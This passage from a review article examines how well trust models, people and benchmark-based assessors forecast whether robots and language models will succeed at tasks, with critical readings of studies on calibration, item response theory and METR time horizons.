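expected profit = trust × reward for success − cost of using that agent.

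The experiment used 500 simulated tasks and was repeated ten times. Harder tasks had higher rewards and costs. If *d* is the sum of a task's two requirements, the reward was *d*/2, and the cost was *d*/8 for the robot and *d*/3 for the human. A robot certain to succeed would earn 3*d*/8 after costs, more than the *d*/6 a human could earn at best, so the method gave the robot every task within its capabilities. For tasks beyond the robot, the method chose the human only if trust in the human was above 5/12, or about 0.42. Below that, it still chose the robot, because a failure by the robot cost less.

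Ali and colleagues compared the method with random assignment and with an earlier method that assigns each task to the cheapest capable agent and discards tasks that neither can do. The table gives the median share of tasks completed and the median share of the maximum possible profit earned.

| Information about the human | Method | Tasks completed | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Trust-based | 80% | 47% |
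| Accurate | Earlier method | 79% | 38% |
| Not used | Random | 66% | 10% |
| Learned during the tasks | Trust-based | 77% | 41% |
| Overestimated by 0.1 | Earlier method | 79% | 38% |

The trust-based method did not complete significantly more tasks than the earlier method when both had accurate information (*p* = 0.059). When the trust-based method had to learn the human's capabilities, it completed significantly fewer tasks than the earlier method, even though the earlier method used inaccurate information.

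The trust-based method's higher profit depends partly on the scoring. The earlier method discarded tasks that neither agent could do, but Ali and colleagues still counted each one as a failure and charged either the human's or the robot's cost for it, chosen at random. The trust-based method gave most of these tasks to the robot, whose cost was lower. If discarded tasks had cost nothing, the earlier method's disadvantage would have shrunk or disappeared.

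The simulation is also a weak test of the trust estimates. For tasks beyond the robot's capabilities, estimates of 0.50 and 0.95 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.42, so a badly calibrated estimate can still produce good assignments. The simulation also gave the method the exact requirements of every task and generated results from a curve on which harder tasks were always less likely to succeed.

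The method learned quickly under these conditions. For each capability, Ali and colleagues added the two limits' distances from the true value. Between the human's fifth and twentieth tasks, the median total fell from 0.57 to 0.14 for one capability and from 0.42 to 0.13 for the other. But an unlucky early failure at an easy task could set the human's estimated capability too low. The method would then give the human fewer tasks and collect fewer results that could correct the estimate. The baggage record has a similar flaw if staff search only the bags that the aid marks as suspect.

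The benefit of using trust to assign tasks may also depend on team size. *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) compares four trust models with a method that ignores trust. Using trust generally led to better assignments in teams of ten humans and ten robots than in smaller teams. This result is also about assignments rather than forecasts.

### Testing forecasts on real performers

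A person's results also depend on willingness. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) argues that a person must choose to do a task as well as be able to do it, and finds that people's choices often reflect a trade-off between rewards and drawbacks such as time and effort. If a capable person skips a tedious task and the robot records a failure, the capability-interval model will underestimate that person's capability. Asking people what they are willing to do could prevent this. In one of Centeio Jorge's studies, people wanted robots to take their preferences into account, but only when the work was not critical.

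Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, doubt that anyone can check directly whether a robot's trust in a person matches that person's trustworthiness, because there is no ground truth to compare it with. They suggest judging models of the robot's trust by whether they improve the team's performance and people's satisfaction and trust. They propose an experiment in which a person and a software agent do simulated rescue missions together, with the agent taking on the tasks the person likes least.

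Their objection is reasonable for trustworthiness as a general trait, which may include honesty and good intentions. But the capability-interval model predicts only the probability that a particular task will succeed, and an observer can usually see whether it does. After enough tasks, researchers could use the Brier score to check whether the model forecasts success better than separate success counts for easy and hard tasks. Neither Azevedo-Sa and colleagues nor Ali and colleagues made this comparison with a real robot or person. Team performance is a poor substitute for it because inaccurate forecasts can still lead to good task assignments.

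Real-world tests are also scarce elsewhere in robotics. Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed 101 computational trust models published between 2013 and 2023. Of the models not designed for a particular type of robot, 37 relied on simulations or online studies, and only three were tested with people using a working system.

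## Experiments comparing people's estimates with the accuracy of AI models

Some experiments ask people how often an AI system is right, or whether a particular answer is right, and then compare their replies with the system's actual performance. Asking how often the system is right tests only how well people estimate its average accuracy. Asking about particular answers can also test whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

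### Learning an aid's success rate

In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019), 30 people checked drinking glasses for a factory without seeing them. A decision aid turned on a red light if it classed a glass as faulty. The participant then chose to pass or examine the glass, and the screen showed whether the glass was faulty. After each glass, participants estimated how often the aid had been right so far and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Each person used seven aids for 30 glasses each, and the aids' accuracy ranged from 30 to 90 per cent.

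People learned these success rates quickly. After one glass, their trust did not differ significantly between aids. After five, average trust was higher the more accurate the aid was, and by the 25th glass it had settled. People's final estimates of accuracy were close for the aids that were right at least 70 per cent of the time, but off by more than 10 percentage points for the three least accurate aids.

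Participants' trust in an aid rose over time if it was right more than 70 per cent of the time and fell if it was less accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that designers treat 70 per cent as a threshold, but it may only reflect what participants expected at the start, since people who expect an aid to be right about 70 per cent of the time will come to trust it more if it does better and less if it does worse. All the participants had practised with an aid that was always right, and different practice might have moved the threshold.

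The participants could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because the light was their only information about each glass. Their best strategy was therefore to follow any aid that was right more than half the time and do the opposite of any aid that was right less than half the time. Instead, they followed good aids too rarely and bad aids too often. Yu and colleagues fitted the line

share of advice followed = 0.521 + 0.47 × estimated accuracy.

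For a person who estimates the aid's accuracy correctly, this line implies the following results:

| Aid's accuracy | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 86% | 90% |
| 70% | 85% | 64% | 70% |
| 50% | 76% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 66% | 44% | 70% |

The line covers all 30 glasses, and people became warier of bad aids as the trials went on. In the last five trials, people who estimated an aid's accuracy at 21 to 30 per cent still followed it 54 per cent of the time. If the aid is right a quarter of the time, following it that often gives 48 per cent correct decisions, compared with 75 per cent for always doing the opposite. As in van Maanen's button task, people were better at estimating accuracy than at acting on their estimates.

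### When a trust rating is nearly an accuracy estimate

Yu's participants saw the true result every time, which is rare outside a laboratory. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions by a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs, but were never told which were right. For each prediction, they saw the photograph, the program's cancer score, a score for the prediction's reliability and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on scales from 0 to 100.

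On a scale from 0 to 1, people's trust in the program averaged 0.70 and their estimates of its accuracy averaged 0.72. The correlation between the two was 0.87, so they shared about three-quarters of their variance. Average trust did not differ significantly from the program's true accuracy on the cases people had seen, and neither did estimated accuracy in four of the five experimental groups.

People therefore seem to have been about right on average, but the researchers warn that this could be a coincidence. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the program's accuracy varied between sets. If people had noticed the program's mistakes, their ratings should have varied too, but which set they saw explained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in trust and estimated accuracy.

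The set explained much more of the variance, about 31 per cent on average, in the gap between trust and various measures of the program's performance. The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality, but the same result could appear if nobody noticed any. If everyone gave a rating of 0.70 regardless of what they saw, those who saw a set with 70 per cent accuracy would have an error of 0, and those who saw a set with 60 per cent accuracy would have an error of 0.10. The set would then explain all the variance in the errors, because the ratings would be the same for every set.

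The researchers compared each person's average rating with the program's performance. That comparison cannot show whether people rated correct predictions higher than wrong ones.

If a trust rating is nearly an accuracy estimate, researchers can compare it with a system's measured accuracy. But they then learn little from it about other parts of trust, such as whether someone would depend on the program for their own diagnosis. Asking three similar questions about the same prediction may also have exaggerated the overlap between trust and estimated accuracy, since people may repeat their answers. A trust rating that closely matches someone's accuracy estimate can still be wrong, because a person who badly overestimates the program's accuracy will probably trust it too much as well.

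The experiment also tested whether telling people about the program's limitations improves their estimates. One group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. This group trusted the program more than the group that received the least information (0.73 against 0.67) and estimated its accuracy to be higher (0.75 against 0.69). The warning may not have caused the difference, because the warned group also saw two example predictions, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of a group that saw two such examples without the warning. Raising people's estimates improves calibration only if those estimates were too low.

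### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can try a language model on every question before deciding what to use it for, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this process the human generalisation function. It takes a question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and returns a person's estimate of the probability that the model will answer the second question correctly. Soh and colleagues' trust transfer is the same idea applied to robots.

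Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and a collection of harder problems. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues used early responses to find pairs more likely to change people's minds.

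They then fitted several models to predict whether a person's estimate would change. They evaluated each model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the estimate changed than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Basis of prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
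| The same, plus whether both questions come from one task | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 0.64 |
| BERT, a small language model from 2018, fitted to the survey | 0.81 |

The wording of the questions therefore predicts fairly well how people generalise. The fitted BERT model predicts an average 46 per cent chance that people change their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32 per cent after a right one. It also captures some effects of difficulty. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour hardly affects what people expect on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to do so. The capability-interval model similarly assumes that failure at an easy task is evidence against success at harder ones.

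People's generalisations about what a language model can do may be predictable but wrong. Vafa and colleagues show that when they are wrong, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so they give it only arithmetic questions and it gets them all right. The user then sees the second model solve hard calculus problems and trusts it with all three subjects. If each subject supplies a third of the questions, the second model gets only two-thirds of them right.

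To see whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight language models with people's beliefs about them, as predicted by the fitted BERT model. If *b* is the predicted belief that an answer will be right, the score is *b* when the answer is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, divided by the average of the highest possible scores. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the language model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent for α = 1 and 99 per cent for α = 99.

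| Language model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold and the worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

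Neither column is strong evidence about how well people understand these models. With α = 1, the score is 1 minus the mean absolute error, so it can rise just because a model is right more often. Someone who put the chance of a correct answer at 62 per cent for every question would score 0.45 with a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and 0.57 with one that is right 80 per cent of the time, even though these estimates don't distinguish the questions either model gets right from those it gets wrong.

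With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that the average predicted belief on those questions was a little over 0.6, about the same as for Alpaca. Their scores differ by only 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain some of the difference. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse when people use it, but these scores do not show that GPT-4 did much worse than Alpaca.

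The scores also combine calibration and discrimination, so they don't measure how good people were at each separately. The beliefs are predictions for someone who has seen a single answer, and people who had used GPT-4 for a week might have had very different beliefs.

### Do people know which questions are hard?

People might judge a language model more accurately if they could use a question's difficulty as a guide. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this with 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. The tests covered sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable.

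Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail. For science, they used people's ratings of the questions. For the other subjects, they chose features that matched people's expectations well, such as the number of letters in an anagram. On this scale, unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto has a difficulty of 92.

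The models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder, and the correlation was high in almost every case. People's judgements of difficulty therefore help to predict which questions a model is likely to get right. They can't be used to estimate a model's average accuracy, because the scale describes how often people would fail. A geography question that 92 per cent of people would get wrong may be easy for a model trained on much of the internet.

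A high correlation between question difficulty and a model's success rate does not mean the model is reliable on easy questions. If its success rate fell steadily from 60 per cent on the easiest questions to zero on the hardest, difficulty would rank the success rates perfectly, but the model would still get four in ten of the easiest questions wrong. No Llama model reached 60 per cent on the easiest questions in any subject. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and science was the only subject in which it made almost no errors across a range of easy questions.

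Zhou and colleagues also asked people to mark the models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure. People often accepted wrong answers. Such mistakes were rare enough for safe use only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Futurism, reporting on the study, said 10 to 40 per cent of judgements were wrong. People also did not reject more answers as questions got harder, although they could recognise hard questions and the models made more mistakes on them.

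This may be partly because the models' mistakes became less obvious. Early models often responded to hard questions without answering them, while later models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, more often gave plausible wrong answers.

The error rates are now out of date. The newest models in the study are from 2023, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or advanced reasoning methods. A model that uses a calculator, for example, may be just as accurate on sums with more digits. The finding that people accept plausible wrong answers may hold for longer, because it depends less on which questions a model gets wrong.

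### Telling right answers from wrong ones

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, which gives some indication of which answers are wrong. Users normally see only the text, not these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's confidence with the confidence of people who had read its explanation.

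In the first experiment, 122 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Language model | Answers correct | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, people's confidence |
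|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at it.

People also misjudged the models' average accuracy, mostly by overestimating it. Their confidence in GPT-3.5's answers differed from its success rate by about 29 percentage points. The choice of questions probably widened this gap. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so people saw far more answers the model was unsure of than they would have in a random sample. Someone who knew roughly how accurate GPT-3.5 usually is on MMLU would have been overconfident on this set. The overestimate may therefore not apply to ordinary use, but the choice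 of questions is a weaker explanation for people's difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and the evidence favoured there being no real difference between the two. People seem to have taken length itself as a sign of quality.

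People were least confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure" and most confident when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore reanalysed only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant had used a chatbot that consistently worded its answers this way.

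Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Most knew too little about the subject to correct a mistake even when they suspected one.

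A model's internal confidence also limits what better wording can achieve, because it separates correct answers from wrong ones imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of language models and tasks, for a method that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. In the paper's example, a model with well-calibrated confidence gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones, or at least 38 of the 75 correct answers in every 100.

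### Does better information change what people do?

Knowing which answers are doubtful should be more useful to people who can look things up. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini and could check its answers by searching the web or following links. The researchers had chosen four correct answers and four wrong ones, so the experiment tested whether people could tell them apart, not whether they knew the model's usual accuracy.

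One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or coloured highlighting on the more uncertain words. None of these displays reliably improved the accuracy of people's answers.

The displays did change people's behaviour, though not always for the better. Highlighting individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also checked fewer answers elsewhere, perhaps because the scores seemed like a substitute for checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for any display to help. The scores may also have been poor guides, since the researchers deliberately kept cases in which the model was confident and wrong.

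In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond to better-calibrated probabilities. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans, with help from a program that predicted repayment. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

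Calibration reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It had no significant effect on how much people trusted the program or how closely their decisions followed its predictions. Trust was lowest when the researchers introduced a much larger fault by replacing the true outcomes with random ones.

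Participants had little chance of noticing the better calibration. If a program is right 80 per cent of the time, its success rate over 20 cases typically varies by about 9 percentage points through luck alone, which is as large as the improvement. An observer who used the Beta model could not have detected the improvement reliably either. The result therefore does not show that people would ignore better calibration over hundreds of forecasts.

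Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the settings in this study, a stated 90 per cent feels like about 79 per cent, and 10 per cent like about 17 per cent. The researchers therefore made the calibrated probabilities more extreme, so that a true 80 per cent chance would appear as 90 per cent or more.

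With the adjustment, people's decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone in both experiments, but their trust ratings still did not change. Part of the effect may be statistical, because spreading the probabilities further apart can raise their correlation with people's decisions even if people do not weigh them differently. The adjustment also makes the displayed probabilities less accurate. Someone who takes a stated 90 per cent at face value, or who learns from experience that it means 80, would be worse off than with the calibrated figure. The researchers measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not whether people cancelled fewer outings on dry days or approved fewer bad loans.

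## Benchmark studies that forecast success from measured results

Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a way to check the results, give AI developers thousands of recorded successes and failures for each model. Researchers use these records to forecast whether a model will succeed at a task it has not tried. A model's overall success rate cannot do this well because it pools easy and hard tasks and so gives the same forecast for every task.

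### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

A Rasch model estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit a grid of past results. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so analysts usually set the average ability to zero. The capability-interval model uses the same curve when β and ζ are both 1, but someone must specify how much ability a task requires.

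*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the Rasch model to 11 AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps using software tools. Each agent attempted 250 computer-security tasks four times. The agents fell into three tiers, with predicted success rates of 77, 61 and 42 per cent on the task of median difficulty. Putting those rates into the formula gives θ − *b* values of 1.21, 0.45 and −0.32, which lead to these forecasts for other tasks:

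| Task | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points easier than the median | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| Median | 77% | 61% | 42% |
| Two points harder than the median | 31% | 17% | 9% |

Every agent attempted every task equally often, so the abilities fitted by the Rasch model rank the agents in the same order as their success rates. The model also forecasts success on individual tasks. It works poorly for tasks that every agent always solved or never solved, because those results put no limit on how easy or hard the task could be.

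Forecasts may also need more than one ability score per model. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence that language models have two distinct planning abilities. If a model is good at one and bad at the other, a single score would make forecasts too low for tasks that need the first and too high for tasks that need the second.

The Rasch model's main limitation as a forecaster is that it cannot estimate a task's difficulty until some agents have attempted it. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.937 for a fitted Rasch model, but on the same results used to fit it. This shows that one ability per agent and one difficulty per task summarise those results well, but not how well anyone could forecast results on a new task.

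### Training one model to predict another

An assessor is a separate model trained to predict whether an AI system will succeed at a task. It learns from descriptions of past tasks and the system's results on them, so it can make a prediction before the system runs. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes early work in which a small assessor identified almost half of a larger language model's failures in advance. An assessor that rejected every task would catch every failure, so the usefulness of this result also depends on how many tasks the assessor would have rejected that the larger model would have completed successfully.

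Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, combined this idea with item response theory to forecast coding agents' results. They fitted a Rasch model to past results and had a language model rate each task on 15 features, such as how easy the work is to check for correctness. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the ratings. To forecast an agent's result on a new task, they subtracted the predicted difficulty from the agent's known ability.

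The table gives the AUC of these forecasts. The last column shows a Rasch model fitted to data that included the results it was predicting, so its AUC is the best this method could do.

| Test | Agent's average success rate | Forecast from ratings | Rasch model that saw the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
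| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Whole benchmark new, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark new, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The average success rate scores above 0.5 only because the test pools many agents, and strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. The difference between the first two columns therefore measures how much the ratings add. The ratings improved the forecasts in every test, but on a completely new benchmark the forecasts were still far from the best possible.

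The ratings also drew on information that someone deciding whether to give an agent a real job would not have, including an expert's solution and the tests that check the work. When the language model saw only the problem statement, the AUC for new tasks dropped to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified. On GSO it was 0.710, no better than using the agent's average.

Ge and colleagues had more success forecasting results for new pairings of language models and scaffolds that had already been tested in other pairings. They split an agent's ability into one number for its language model and another for its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecasts for new pairings had an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for forecasts based on each task's average success rate. The predicted ability was about as accurate as an estimate from testing the agent on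 ten random tasks, and it gave no advantage once the agent had been tested on about 40. The method cannot handle an entirely new language model. AUC measures only discrimination, so none of these scores measures how well calibrated the forecasts are.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) measured both calibration and discrimination across a much wider range of subjects in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The study's lead researchers also worked on the 2024 comparison of easy and hard questions. The figures below come from the preprint, which has since been published in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

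The researchers wrote 18 rating guides, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of fields such as natural science. The other two cover volume and atypicality, which make a question harder without requiring more skill. Volume is based on how long a competent person would need, and atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

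As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10ˡ⁻¹ can meet a demand at level *l*, so one in 100 can at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. A question about whether someone will act on a false belief might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with quantities.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five of the study's researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three of them rating each question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is conventionally considered good. Raters who had not worked on the study might agree with GPT-4o less.

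### Reading an ability profile

An ability profile gives a model's level on each of the 18 scales. To find a model's level for natural science, the researchers use only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the natural-science demand. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a falling curve to the rates. The model's level is the point at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

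For Llama 3.1 405B, the curve crosses 50 per cent at level 4.3. The model answered 62 per cent of these questions correctly, but that figure depends on the mix of difficulty levels. Repeating the level 5 questions until they dominated the test would lower the success rate to below 40 per cent, while the ability would stay at 4.3. Unlike a Rasch ability, this ability also stays the same when other models are added to the comparison. The model fails half the time at level 4.3, so an ability of 4.3 does not mean that it can reliably answer questions up to that level.

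Comparing abilities with demands can suggest why a model will fail. In the preprint's example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The researchers predict failure because the model's second ability is two levels below what the task demands.

Turning such a comparison into a probability is harder. One method tested in the study puts each difference into the Rasch formula and averages the results. The four differences in the example become 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary average is 0.67, and their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 0.52. Neither average forecasts a failure, because the three high values offset the low one. Across all 15 language models, a compromise between the two averages had an AUC of 0.757, but its forecasts were badly calibrated.

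### How well the demands predict success

Zhou and colleagues got better forecasts by training an assessor for each language model. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its only inputs were the 19 numbers describing a question. They compared it with a random forest that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a small Llama model trained on the full text.

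The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate language models. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gap between forecast and actual success rate in each band.

| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks: AUC | Error | New tasks: AUC | Error | New benchmarks: AUC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
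| Word summaries | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.480 | 0.114 |
| Full text | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the full text at separating successes from failures, but their calibration error was a quarter as large. On new benchmarks, the ratings did better on both measures. The word summaries did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because words that went with success on one benchmark went with failure on another. Using a model's average success rate as the prediction would give an AUC of 0.5 in every setting, because it is the same for every question.

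In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people who had read a language model's answers and explanations had an AUC of about 0.59. The assessor did better without seeing any answers, although the questions and most of the models were different.

The forecasts were weakest for the most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1, on new benchmarks, where users might need them most. Its AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. If they are right, assessors for today's much stronger models will need much harder benchmarks.

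The questions were also more clear-cut than everyday requests. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with several valid answers, then removed about 27 per cent of the questions collected, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the official answer looked wrong or two AI graders disagreed. This makes sense for testing an assessor, since nobody can predict errors in an answer key. But users ask ambiguous questions, and the published error rates do not cover them.

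### Forecasts from how long a task takes people

A simpler way to forecast success uses only the time that a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon: the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Their organisation, METR, tests AI agents and fits a curve that can be written as

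chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(*h* / *t*))),

where *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a human expert needs. This is the Rasch formula with the logarithm of time in place of difficulty, plus a slope, β. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averages roughly 0.6 on its original tasks. METR treats the link between time and success as too weak to use if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models tested.

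For a system with a four-hour horizon, the two slopes give these forecasts:

| Time a person needs | β = 0.6 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 62% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 38% |

At the steeper slope, a user who wanted an 80 per cent chance of success from a system with a four-hour horizon would have to keep to tasks of about 48 minutes, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that users can confidently hand over four-hour tasks. METR (2026) also warns that the horizon is not how long an AI system can work alone, since AI systems usually finish a task much faster than people do.

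Human time tracks difficulty well across a wide range of tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results alone, using a version of item response theory with a separate slope for each task. The estimated difficulty and the logarithm of human time shared 81 per cent of their variance, and each extra point of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time. But the tasks ranged from single computer actions to AI research projects, so human time could separate those extremes very well and still be little help in predicting which of two three-hour tasks an agent will fail.

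Horizons can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time. If only those 14 tasks set the horizon and all were about equally long, going from seven successes to eight would lengthen it by about 40 per cent at a slope of 0.6. Results on other tasks would reduce this effect. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

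### When the record misleads

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and gets 60 per cent of the other 70 right. It answers 72 correctly, so a forecast based on that result would be 12 percentage points too high for fresh questions. An assessor trained on those results learns the same inflated rate unless its inputs identify which questions the model had seen.

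The atypicality rating is meant to supply that information, but it is GPT-4o's guess at how common a question is and is not based on a search of any training data. Zhou and colleagues found that atypicality, volume and the chance of guessing wrong alone gave an AUC of 0.742 on familiar tasks, but only 0.644 on new benchmarks. A fair amount of the predictability of benchmark results therefore has to do with how the questions are built and how well known they are, and much of it does not carry over to new benchmarks.

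Results also change with the set-up. Zhou and colleagues list sensitivity to prompt wording as one reason success is hard to predict. If a model solves a problem 80 per cent of the time with one wording and 60 per cent with another, and both wordings get the same demand ratings, the assessor has to give both the same forecast. In the study, o1 ran at its lowest reasoning effort, so its results may not reliably predict how it performs at a higher setting. Ge and colleagues partly address the problem by estimating a separate ability for the scaffold, but each new scaffold still needs testing.

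Another concern is that the demand scales describe what is hard for people, which may differ from what is hard for AI systems. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review by one of the study's co-authors, points out that AI systems good at advanced mathematics may struggle with a long game such as Pokémon. The assessor learns from the model's own results how much each demand matters, if at all, so human judgement decides only which features the assessor can use. This is still a limit, because the assessor cannot learn the effect of a difficulty that nobody rated. The current scales cover only text and leave out skills such as navigation.

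### When people decide what counts as success

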